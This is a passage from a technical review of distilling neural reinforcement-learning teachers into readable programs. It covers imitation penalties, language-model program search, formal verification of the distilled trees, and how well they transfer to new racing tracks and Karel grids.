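The closest modern work to adaptive teaching is in robotics, where the student has less information than its teacher. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher that received exact positions and a neural student that received camera images. At each step, they subtracted from the teacher's reward the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, which measures how much the two distributions differ. This steers the teacher away from situations in which the student can't imitate it. They also used the gradient of the same divergence to move the teacher's actions directly towards the student's.

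In a small maze, the teacher could tell the safe path from lava, but the student could not. When an ordinary teacher walked through the maze, its students failed. The penalised teacher walked around the outside instead, and its student reached the goal in every test.

In a flying task, the penalised teacher learned to point the quadcopter's camera in the direction of flight, so that the student could see the obstacles ahead. In a third task, the teacher learned to make a robot arm open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. The table gives the student's average success rate and its standard deviation, over three training runs for the quadcopter and five for the drawer.

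| Method | Quadcopter | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.31 |
| Shared network layers, no penalty | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.18 |
| Shared network layers and penalty | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

Most of the improvement over DAgger on the quadcopter, and half of the improvement on the drawer, came from letting the teacher and student share the layers that turn features into actions. A program can't share layers with a network, so the relevant comparison for a program is between the second and third rows. The gain from the penalty is small on the quadcopter, given the spread between runs, and larger on the drawer. Removing only the reward penalty lowered success on the drawer to 0.74, and removing only the direct pull lowered it to 0.47, with a very large spread.

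Rendering an image for every step is slow, so Messikommer and colleagues trained a third network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's inputs, and used its predictions in the penalty. Such a network could also be useful when the student is a program, because it could supply the gradient that the program lacks. Their experiments did not test this, as they included no symbolic students.

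### What does an imitable teacher give up?

In the original robot experiments, the penalty barely reduced the teachers' performance. With or without it, all the quadcopter teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time and all the drawer teachers always succeeded. The parking plans also kept their perfect scores. When several strategies work equally well, the penalty can shift the teacher towards one of them without making it less successful.

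When the easy strategy earns less, too heavy a penalty can make the teacher prefer to fail. In the obstacle example, suppose the student's moves have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. From the leftmost position, the nearest safe move is 0.4 from that mean, which lowers the log-probability by $0.4^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 8$. Passing the obstacle raises $\lambda R$ by $\lambda$. The teacher therefore makes the safe move when $\lambda = 100$, but when $\lambda = 5$ it scores higher by copying the student and crashing.

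The clearest evidence of a serious drawback comes from *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), which applied the method of Messikommer and colleagues to four new tasks and chose the penalty's weight by grid search. In Corners, for example, the target is one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The first three rows give success rates, and the last gives returns.

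| Task | Ordinary teacher | Its DAgger student | Penalised teacher | Its student | RAIL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| QuarterCheetah | 2,187 | −484 | 963 | 721 | 2,628 | 2,510 |

On QuarterCheetah, the penalty reduced the teacher's return by more than half, but the student still did much better than one trained with DAgger. On CollectHealth, the penalty reduced the teacher's return slightly, and the student did worse than one trained with DAgger. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off between performing the task well and being easy to imitate, but it tests a method very similar to RAIL, so it adds little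 independent support.

RAIL avoids the penalty by restricting the information the teacher receives. It trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce the same code when the observations show the same situation. Because the codes must match, the encoders learn to leave out information that only the teacher has. The teacher then learns from reward, with only the code as input. In Corners, a separate network could identify the target corner from the code only 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but it could identify the agent's own position perfectly. The teacher therefore had to learn to search the corners, and the student could use the same policy.

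This worked only because training on reward could not change the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let it change them, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.28, presumably because the encoder had started to let the hidden information through.

If the program can read only some of the sensors, the simplest way to adapt the neural teacher is to train it on those same sensors. That would remove one cause of the representation gap. It would not help when a tree has too few leaves or a language has too few kinds of formula, because a network with the right inputs can still compute functions that no short program can. Those cases still need a penalty or a limit such as PROPEL's.

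The RAIL results also show that the distillation gap can be a misleading measure of success, because a penalty can shrink the gap by making the teacher worse. One variant of RAIL had a gap of only 9 points on QuarterCheetah, compared with 117 for the full method, but its student earned 2,343 and the full method's earned 2,510. Success should be measured by the student's own return, compared with the best result from any other method. By that standard the penalised teachers did badly, because on all four tasks their students did worse than a student trained directly on reward without a teacher. The student without a teacher succeeded every time in Corners and TunnelVision, scored 0.78 on CollectHealth and earned 1,824 on QuarterCheetah.

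## Can one enlarge the language or do without the teacher?

PROPEL and adaptive teaching keep the student's language fixed and bring the teacher closer to it. One can instead enlarge the language until it contains a program that behaves like the teacher. In principle this always works, because a program that can call neural networks can call the teacher itself. But a program that relies on neural networks is harder to read and check, which defeats much of the purpose of distilling the policy into a program.

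### Longer programs and neural skills

Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole lists performed much better in a richer language but grew to about 34 rules. A person can still follow a list that long, but as a program grows, checking it can become harder much faster than reading it does. To prove something about ten steps of a decision tree's behaviour, a solver may have to consider every possible sequence of leaves. A tree with 16 leaves has $16^{10}$ of these, about a trillion, and a tree with 32 leaves has about a thousand times as many. Solvers can usually rule out most of the sequences early, but they aren't guaranteed to.

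A program can stay short if it calls trained networks as ready-made functions. Qiu and Zhu trained each of these skills separately, for half a million or a million simulation steps, before the program search began. Their program for the half-cheetah that jumps three hurdles is a single line:

```
action = 95% forward(state) + 5% jump(state)
```

This program has no conditions and never changes the mixture, yet it does well on the task. It is easy to read, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about how the robot clears a hurdle, because that knowledge is in two networks, each with two layers of 256 units. A solver would have to analyse both networks and the robot's physics.

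Some checking is still possible at the level of skills. Qiu and Zhu also gave their ant robot three harder tasks: walking round a maze, pushing a block out of the way, and pushing a block into a gap to use it as a bridge. They represented each task as a grid and specified what each skill should do, such as moving the ant one cell up. A constraint solver then found a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. In simulation, the robot reached the goal in 84%, 94% and 65% of runs, respectively. The plans are correct on the grid, so the failures must come from movements that did not match their specifications.

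### A vocabulary that grows when a program fails

In these methods, a person has to choose the skills and the conditions that the language offers. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, present a method called RoboScribe that finds both. It learns from 50 demonstrations, which a person records by steering a simulated robot arm, instead of from a neural teacher. To learn to pick up a block and put it somewhere, it proceeds as follows:

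1. **Try one controller.** Train a single neural controller for the whole task by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise.
2. **Compare success with failure.** If the controller fails, collect the states just before success in the demonstrations and the states that the controller reached.
3. **Find a test that separates them.** Fit a decision tree to the two sets. It might find that the distance between gripper and block is below some constant, which means that the gripper is holding the block.
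4. **Split the task.** Add this test to the vocabulary as a subgoal. Train one controller to reach the subgoal and another to finish the task from there.
5. **Repeat** for any part that still fails.

Each new test also makes training easier. The original reward is almost always 0, but a reward based on the distance in the test rises steadily as the gripper approaches the block.

If the same subgoal recurs with different objects, RoboScribe writes a loop. It works out the order by comparing the moments when the demonstrator handled each object with the moments before and after. In plainer notation, its program for building a tower is:

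```
while some block b is not in place,
      and every block with a lower target is in place:
    run the grasping network until the gripper holds b
    run the placing network until b is in place
```

Across seven tasks, RoboScribe needed between 2.2 and 5.6 refinements on average. For picking up and placing one block, 10 demonstrations worked as well as 50.

The outline of such a program is easy to read and correct. In one test, Cui and colleagues moved the targets for a block-pushing task into a line near the table's edge, where blocks pushed in the wrong order can get in the way. Given demonstrations of the right order, RoboScribe changed the program's loop condition without retraining any network, and the new program succeeded 86.3% of the time. A neural policy retrained on the new layout succeeded 81.3% of the time.

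The learned vocabulary isn't always so clear. In one of five runs on the pushing task, RoboScribe added a condition that combined two distances and an angle, because an imperfect controller had pushed the block almost to the target and then moved away. The condition therefore partly describes a fault in the controller.

RoboScribe also accepts a program once it succeeds often enough in simulated trials, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. The loop above is logically correct for a tower of any height, but after training on four-block towers, the program completed 55% of five-block towers and 15% of six-block towers. This was presumably because the networks placed blocks less reliably at heights not included in training.

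The same comparison of successes and failures could help with a neural teacher, because states where the teacher succeeds but the distilled program fails would suggest which test the language lacks.

### Taking only the structure from a teacher

A teacher can be useful even if the finished program behaves quite differently. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, imitate a player only to find a sketch, then improve the program by playing games. Their strongest method uses simulated annealing, a search that replaces a random part of the current program and decides whether to keep the change. It always keeps an improvement. It keeps a change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability

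$$e^{-\beta\Delta/T},$$

where $\beta$ is fixed and the temperature $T$ falls during the search. At their settings, the search keeps a program that wins one percentage point less often 98% of the time at the start, but only 14% of the time at the end.

One of their tests was Can't Stop, a dice game in which players advance markers up columns. After each roll, a player can stop and secure that turn's progress, or roll again and risk losing it. For the first hour of the two-day run, the search looks for programs that resemble the teacher. Whenever it finds a closer imitation, it also measures that program's win rate over 1,000 games against a strong existing strategy. For the remaining time, it starts from the program with the highest win rate and tries to raise that rate directly, without using the teacher.

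The teacher can be very weak. One teacher chose moves at random and won only about 2.8% of its games against the existing strategy. The search used three games. But a random player stops about half the time, so its games contain many secured positions. To reproduce those positions, a program needs a rule for when to stop, such as adding up a score for each marker and comparing the total with a threshold. The second search can then improve the scores while keeping most of that structure. Only searches that began this way produced programs that beat the existing strategy in more than half their games.

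The search's results depend heavily on how it measures resemblance. A good player of Can't Stop rolls again in most states and stops at a few crucial moments. If a player stops at one decision in ten, a program that never stops still agrees with it 90% of the time. Counting matching actions therefore gave worse sketches than comparing the positions the two players had secured by the end of the game. VIPER addresses the same weakness by giving critical states more weight, but comparing final positions needs no Q-function.

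The second test was MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build barracks and train units to attack each other. One teacher, A3N, plans each unit's moves with a precision that the program language doesn't allow. It also never beat COAC, the winner of the latest competition. Even so, searches that began by imitating A3N produced programs that won almost all their games against COAC. Searches without a teacher never produced a program that could beat COAC on the two larger maps.

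The representation gap does little harm here because the finished program doesn't have to act as the teacher did. The main drawbacks are that the method needs a long search, a fast simulator and a measure of resemblance that someone has to design for each game. Medeiros and colleagues also trained each program to beat one particular opponent, so the win rates are weak evidence of how the programs would do against others.

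### Training a blend of programs on reward

Qiu and Zhu's programs, which outscored imitating programs in most of the earlier comparisons, had no teacher to copy. Their method trains all the permitted programs together and then selects one:

1. **List the choices.** As in the TORCS grammar, $E$ can become a controller $C$ or an `if`, here `if B then C else E`, and so on up to a depth limit. The result is a derivation tree that contains every permitted program.
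2. **Blend the options.** Give each option $i$ a weight $w_i$. The output at that point is an average of the options' outputs,
$$E(s) = \sum_i \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}\,E_i(s).$$
This weighting, called a softmax, makes the shares positive and ensures that they add up to 1.
3. **Smooth the `if`.** Its output becomes $\sigma(B(s))\,C(s) + (1-\sigma(B(s)))\,E(s)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
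4. **Train on reward.** A policy-gradient algorithm called TRPO adjusts the constants inside the programs while the weights stay fixed, then adjusts the weights while the constants stay fixed. These two updates alternate until the reward stops improving.
5. **Extract one program.** Starting at the top of the tree, keep the option with the largest weight at each choice and delete the rest. Then train the remaining program's constants again.

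For example, suppose a single controller outputs 0.2, and an `if` has a condition with value 0.5 and branches that output 1 and −1. Then $\sigma$ gives the first branch a share of 0.62, and the `if` outputs about 0.25. If the weights are 0 for the controller and 1 for the `if`, their shares are 0.27 and 0.73, and the blend outputs about 0.23. Every weight and constant has a small, measurable effect on that output, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each one.

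Extraction keeps the `if`, whose output is still 0.25. Someone who read it as an ordinary `if` would expect 1, because the condition is above zero. The program can therefore mislead a reader unless its conditions are usually far from zero. A program for Mountain Car, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, comes closer to an ordinary `if` because its condition gives the velocity a weight of 128, so even modest speeds strongly favour one branch.

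On three of the four tasks with neural skills, finding the structure and retraining the result took fewer simulation steps in total than training the constants of the final structure from a random start. Calculating an action with the whole blend took only 2.3 milliseconds on the ant tasks, compared with 1.9 for a single program, because the programs in the tree share most of their calculations. However, when the controllers blend skills, the only structural choice in this grammar is the number of branches, so the results are weaker evidence that the method could search a language with many different constructs. Qiu and Zhu's bound on the number of operations grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and they suggest pruning the tree during training for larger grammars.

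The method also needs every construct's output to change smoothly as its constants change. This is true of sums, PID controllers and smoothed `if`s, but not of a queue of places to visit or an ordinary loop that repeats until some condition holds.

### Searching a map of programs

LEAPS, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2021, also learns from reward without a teacher, but its programs can contain loops because it never calculates a program's gradient. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, it first generates random programs from the grammar of Karel, the gridworld language. It then trains one network to turn each program into a list of numbers and another to turn those numbers back into a program. Extra training terms give similar numbers to programs that behave alike.

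To solve a task, LEAPS picks a random point on the map and samples others around it. It decodes each point into a program, runs the program, moves to the average position of the few points whose programs did best, and repeats. On the small grids used for training, LEAPS solved stair-climbing and maze tasks perfectly, but its average return was 0.45 out of 1 on two others.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, note that this approach had produced only programs under 120 tokens long, for tasks under 400 steps. They extend it by finding several such programs and using each one as a mode of a state machine. To keep the modes varied, the search lowers a candidate's score if the candidate is close to an earlier program on the map. It also tests each candidate in random sequences with the earlier programs, so that the modes work well together.

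Each mode remains readable, but a neural network controls the switching between them. Lin and colleagues then extract a readable state machine from that network, so they face the original distillation problem again on a smaller scale.

### Letting a language model write the program

A large language model can propose loops, queues and other structures without following any gradient. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this on SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two cells wide. An agent can't solve it just by following a wall and has to keep track of where it has been. They used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. The model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-Coder, and the score was the reward for reaching the goal.

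After 21 rounds, FunSearch found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on. A queue holds the cells still to explore.

| Policy | 20×20 maps | 100×100 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Program from FunSearch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network trained with PPO | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Here the network could not learn what the program expresses, which is the reverse of the usual representation gap, so distilling the network would only have copied its failure.

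The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The program reads the positions of the goal and all the walls, and plans its whole route before moving. The benchmark is meant for an agent that sees only the cells around it, and the network appears to have had only that local view and its own last action. Rajabpour and colleagues also ran FunSearch only once but trained the network 30 times, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Breadth-first search is in most programming textbooks, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data.

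Because the policy is a program, a reader can find a small mistake in it. The code in the appendix should record the starting cell as visited, but it records the cell's row and column as two separate numbers, so the search may explore that cell twice, which is harmless.

*Program Distillation* applies the idea to all 27 of its control tasks. A language model with fixed weights is both the teacher, which proposes a strategy and writes it as code, and the optimiser, which runs experiments, reads the scores and decides what to revise. Each task begins with a simple working program, and a revision replaces the current program only if it scores higher on a set of development episodes. The final test uses new random seeds. The programs may not import other software, load trained weights, or look up answers by seed. Scores run from 0 to 1 on each task.

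| Policy | 16 continuous tasks | 11 discrete tasks | All 27 | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23.0 |
| Programs by GLM-5.3 | 0.618 | 0.864 | 0.718 | 38.0 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B | 0.343 | 0.588 | 0.443 | 11.8 |
| PPO networks | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5.1 |

The starting programs averaged 0.204, so the best models improved them a great deal. Five of the ten language models scored higher than PPO overall. Most of the advantage is on tasks with a few discrete actions, such as games and grid navigation. On continuous control, the best programs lead by only 0.03, and the networks were a modest baseline, each with two layers of 64 units and a single training run of at most a million steps. A better-trained network could well reverse that lead.

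### A teacher that writes in the student's language

A language model proposes programs directly in the permitted language, so they don't need to be projected into it as a neural teacher's policy does. This removes the loss from imitation, and any remaining shortfall comes from the language or the search. Restricted Python is also far more expressive than the TORCS grammar, which should reduce the loss from the language. But a program in a broad language can be long and hard to verify, and *Program Distillation* does not test whether people can follow the programs it produced.

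The search can also take much larger steps than PROPEL's, because a language model can rewrite half the program at once. Edits that changed a program's structure succeeded about as often as edits that changed only its numbers (33.1% and 34.6%). But the median successful structural edit supplied 9.3% of a run's total improvement, compared with 1.4% for the median successful numerical edit. On average, the first successful revision supplied 69% of the improvement, which suggests that the models often wrote a workable strategy almost immediately.

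It is less clear how much of the result comes from the teacher's knowledge. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 always ran the search while different teacher models proposed the programs. The average score was 0.718 with GLM-5.3's own proposals, 0.705 with those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.646 with those of Qwen3.6-35B. *Program Distillation* takes this as evidence that better teachers produce better programs. However, the search model made a larger difference. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.443 when it did both jobs. Giving the search to GLM-5.3 raised that by 0.203, and also replacing the teacher added only 0.072. Part of the reason may be that GLM-5.3 tried more programs, 453 across all the tasks compared with 92 for Qwen3.6-35B working alone.

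This kind of teacher is also too slow to supply labels for DAgger, which might need thousands in every round. When GLM-5.3 chose every action in cart-pole, it balanced the pole for all 500 steps, but the episode took 9.4 hours. The search therefore has to rely mainly on scores for whole episodes. A neural network could still supply labels quickly. The language model would write the program's structure, and a method like NDPS would fit the program's constants to the network's actions. This might help most on the continuous tasks where the programs' lead is small.

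## Are the distilled programs safer, or better at new tasks, than their teachers?

A distilled program usually earns less reward than its teacher, so the case for using it depends on other advantages. Researchers often claim that software can prove a program safe, and that a program copes better with tasks it was not trained on. The proofs are valid but cover less than one might expect. The programs' slower driving may explain much of the evidence that they do better on new tasks.

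### Proving that a program never loses

Bastani and colleagues checked a distilled program that plays a simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player slides an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. A wall replaces the opponent. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's two coordinates, its speed in each direction, and the paddle's position.

The game can go on forever, so a proof can't check every step. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then covers the next 40 steps, and so on. The limit is 40 because the ball's vertical speed is assumed to be at least 1, so it can cross the screen's height twice in that time.

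Within one leaf of a decision tree, the paddle's move is always the same, and between bounces the ball travels in a straight line. The possible states therefore divide into regions $S_i$, and within each region the next state is a linear function $f_i$ of the present one. Let $Y_0$ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half. A constraint solver called Z3 then looks for states that satisfy

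$$s_0 \in Y_0, \qquad s_t = f_i(s_{t-1}) \text{ whenever } s_{t-1} \in S_i, \qquad s_1, \dots, s_{40} \notin Y_0 .$$

A solution is a counterexample, a specific start from which the ball doesn't come back. If Z3 proves there is no solution, the program can't lose from any of the infinitely many starts in $Y_0$. The tree in this experiment had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, so 40 steps allow $16^{40}$ sequences of leaves, or about $10^{48}$. Every check still took just under five seconds.

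VIPER distilled this tree from a neural network, and both played perfectly in tests. But Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not have this fault, so distillation introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

The counterexample led them to a part of the state space where the tree was making a clearly bad move. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer move there, and Z3 proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked, but that changes the game rather than the program.

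A proof like this applies only to the model it uses, which here has no friction and perfect bounces. Bastani and colleagues had no such model of the real Atari game, so they couldn't prove that their 769-node tree never loses a point. Their cart-pole proof, which took 1.5 seconds, shows only that a pole starting close to upright stays up for ten steps of a 200-step episode, under a linear approximation of the physics.

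### Robustness and stability

Some properties, such as robustness, can be checked without a model of the game. A policy is robust in a state if small changes to the readings don't change its action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of readings, so the solver only has to find the nearest box with a different action. For the Atari tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. It took 36 to 40 seconds for the larger, 7,967-node tree that DAgger had needed for the same score.

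Bastani and colleagues ran the same check on a neural network with Reluplex, a leading tool at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its results were also less precise, to within 0.1 instead of 0.00001. This network was not the tree's teacher, which took the screen image as input. Robustness is a limited form of safety, since a program that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust.

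Those timings date from 2018, and the tools have improved since. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list several newer tools that work directly on trained networks, including a successor to Reluplex. They describe checks of a single decision as the most mature, although the computation needed still grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. Checks over many steps still take a lot of computation, because the solver has to track how the policy and its surroundings affect each other. Trees therefore probably have less of an advantage than they did in checks of single decisions, but a proof like the toy Pong one, which covers a whole rally, is still hard to produce for a network.

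Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that it brings the system to rest at the balance point from any start near upright. The distilled tree earned the full reward of 200, but neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. The reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling, so a policy could earn all of it while wobbling forever.

They solved this by replacing the neural teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a control method that calculates corrective forces from a model of the system. The student was a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. To prove it stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the balance point, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system moves. They found one in 3.9 seconds. It guarantees stability, under a close approximation of the physics,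 whenever all four readings start within 0.03 of zero. The only alternative they knew of for networks, an exhaustive search of the states, had covered a region $10^{-15}$ times the size after ten minutes.

A solver can verify that a program is stable but can't fix one that isn't, and imitating an unstable teacher is unlikely to produce a stable program.

### What the driving proofs guarantee

The proofs about the racing programs are more modest. Verma and colleagues proved that the NDPS accelerator program changes the accelerator setting by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if recent engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total.

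This program is short enough to check the bound by hand. A change of 0.006 in engine speed alters the derivative term by at most $48.79 \times 0.006 \approx 0.29$ and the proportional term by about 0.02. If the car also enters or leaves the narrow strip on the centre line, the target jumps by 0.04, which adds another 0.16 and brings the total to about 0.48. A third of that comes from the `if`, which otherwise hardly affects the driving.

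The accelerator ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee still allows the program to change it by almost half its range in one step. For a steering program, the corresponding limit is 0.11. Z3 proved a similar guarantee for PROPEL's accelerator program in 0.49 seconds, but that guarantee is weaker because Verma and colleagues allowed engine speed to change by only 0.003 and still had to permit a jump of 0.63.

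They also proved that the NDPS accelerator output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03 for sensible readings. They note that this bound is of little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips the output to the permitted range anyway.

None of these results shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the road, like the one used for the bouncing ball.

### Which policy does a proof cover?

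A proof about a distilled program guarantees nothing about the network it was distilled from, so the proof is useful only if the program runs in place of the network. The tree in toy Pong had a fault that its teacher lacked, and the reverse can also happen. A safety property is certain to carry over from one policy to the other only if both act alike in every state that matters, which a representation gap prevents.

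In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that coordinate five to seven simulated drones into decision trees. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of test states. Farooq and Iqbal checked the trees with a model checker, which calculates the probability of events in a formal model, and the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

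A tree that agrees with its network 97.9% of the time still differs from it about four times per drone in a 200-step episode, so Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation. The results were within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated ones. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the calculated results hold for the networks, and they could have tested the networks without distilling them.

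Even the result for the trees is partly statistical. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal considered the drones in pairs and estimated from recorded flights how the others would behave. They calculate that errors in those estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points to their 0.41% estimate for a team of seven. They write that the total would still be well below 1%, but it would be about 2.1%.

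If the program runs in place of the network, its proof applies to the deployed system, but the return is lower. The alternatives are to check the network directly or to let it act under a separate safety rule, called a shield, that can overrule it. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states.

### The early evidence from new tracks

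The claim that programs cope better with new tasks rests largely on experiments in TORCS, a racing simulator. Verma and colleagues trained programs and networks on one track and tested them on others of similar difficulty. The NDPS programs finished all four new tracks. The networks crashed on every one, after average distances ranging from 1,608 to 3,232 metres. The longest average was on Ruudskogen, just short of the track's 3,274-metre lap.

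They also simulated faulty sensors by randomly blocking the readings for engine speed and track position, the two that the programs depend on most. With a blocking probability of 50%, the program drove 1,477 metres on Aalborg before crashing and the network drove 71. At 90%, the distances were 287 and 20. The results on the easier track were similar. The program drove much farther, but neither driver was safe, and the network had not been trained with blank readings.

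The programs' steering also varied less than the network's, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track compared with 0.60. Verma and colleagues call this smoothness, but standard deviation measures how widely the steering varies, not how suddenly it changes. A driver who slowly turned the wheel from one extreme to the other would have a high standard deviation despite steering smoothly.

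PROPEL's tests were larger. Verma and colleagues trained policies on each of five tracks and ran them on the other four, which gives 20 pairs. At least half of the 25 PROPEL programs finished a lap in 10 of the pairs, while at least half of the DDPG networks did so in only 2.

Part of this difference comes from the training. Most of the networks had failed to learn Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, so they were unlikely to do well on other tracks. Without the eight pairs that start from those tracks, the score is 5 to 2. Counting crashed runs also makes it harder for networks to reach a majority. On Aalborg, 15 networks and 22 programs had learned the training track, so a majority of 25 required 13 of the 15 networks to transfer, but only 13 of the 22 programs.

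The programs trained on the two easiest tracks, G-Track and E-Road, crashed on all three harder ones. Verma and colleagues write that PROPEL's generalisation leaves much room for improvement.

### Networks that drive more cautiously

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred well because they drove slowly. To test this, they trained new networks with a more cautious version of the usual TORCS reward, in which progress along the track counts for half as much. Straying from the centre line therefore matters twice as much by comparison, though speed itself isn't penalised. A car pointing straight ahead, halfway to the edge of the track, gets zero reward at any speed, and further out, driving faster lowers its reward.

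The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. The figures in brackets are the shares of cautious networks that finished the new track, out of those that had learned the training track. The first two columns of times come from the 2018 experiments.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (76%) |
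| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (100%) |

Neural networks can therefore transfer to these tracks. The networks trained on Aalborg were also faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, by 33 seconds on Ruudskogen.

The weak point is that few networks learned to drive. Only 13 of 30 networks completed laps of the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 completed laps of Aalborg. The perfect score on the last two tracks therefore comes from four networks. Discarding the failures is reasonable, because they are visible on the training track, but it means more training to get a good driver.

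The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the usual reward from the original paper, which used three networks per track, rather than retraining those networks themselves. Any other difference between the two training set-ups could therefore have contributed. Matched runs with both rewards would settle this.

### Small networks with the program's inputs

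Their second re-run uses Karel, the gridworld for which LEAPS generates programs without a neural teacher. Policies were trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, then tested on the same tasks on 100 by 100 grids. In the original comparison, programs transferred to the larger grids on some tasks, while networks mostly failed.

The two kinds of policy had different inputs, however. A Karel program can ask only a few questions, such as whether the cell ahead is clear, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same local readings as the program, plus its own last action. Here are the average returns on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

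| Policy | Stairs | Maze | Top-off | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, local view | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Small network, local view and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The small network transferred perfectly in four of the five tasks and did better than the programs in three. A policy with a local view can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid has many more ways to solve a small maze, and most of them depend on the maze's size.

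Narrow inputs can also make a task harder to learn. On the small Harvester grids, the network with the local view averaged 0.59 and the one with the whole grid averaged 0.90. The comparison with LEAPS isn't quite even either, because Rajabpour and colleagues tuned their network's settings carefully but took the LEAPS results from the earlier paper. Still, this experiment is stronger than the one on TORCS, because it covers 30 training runs and none needs to be discarded.

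### Did the programs transfer because they were slow?

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring to new tracks if the search could optimise them better for the training track. If so, being slower than the teacher helped the programs on new tracks, and a smaller distillation gap would have made them less safe there.

The NDPS program's code makes this plausible. The program can't detect a bend ahead and aims for the same engine speed almost everywhere, so that speed has to be low enough for the sharpest bend on its training track. It will therefore probably get round any other track whose bends are no sharper. The teacher can brake for bends, so it can drive much faster between them, but it then has to judge each bend correctly.

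PROPEL's results allow a rough check by comparing the policies' approximate speed on their training track (its length divided by the median lap time) with how many of the other four tracks they finished. The networks have no speeds for Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 because most of them crashed there.

| Training track | Program's speed (m/s) | New tracks finished | Network's speed (m/s) | New tracks finished |
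|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine-2 | 15 | 3 of 4 | – | 0 of 4 |
| Aalborg | 18 | 3 of 4 | 26 | 1 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 26 | 2 of 4 | – | 0 of 4 |
| E-Road | 27 | 1 of 4 | 36 | 1 of 4 |
| G-Track | 34 | 1 of 4 | 40 | 0 of 4 |

Programs that were slower in training finished more new tracks. The hand-written controller that PROPEL started from averaged about 10 metres per second and never crashed on any of the five tracks, so PROPEL's training made the programs faster but less reliable on new tracks. Of the programs trained on Aalborg, the NDPS ones finished Alpine-2, while most of the faster PROPEL ones crashed there.

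This is only a correlation. The tracks that force a car to go slowly also have the difficult bends, so the programs trained there may have learned to handle bends better. PROPEL's trees are an exception. Those trained on Alpine-2 averaged only 16 metres per second, but a majority finished just one of the other four tracks. Reading few sensors may also help, as it did in Karel.

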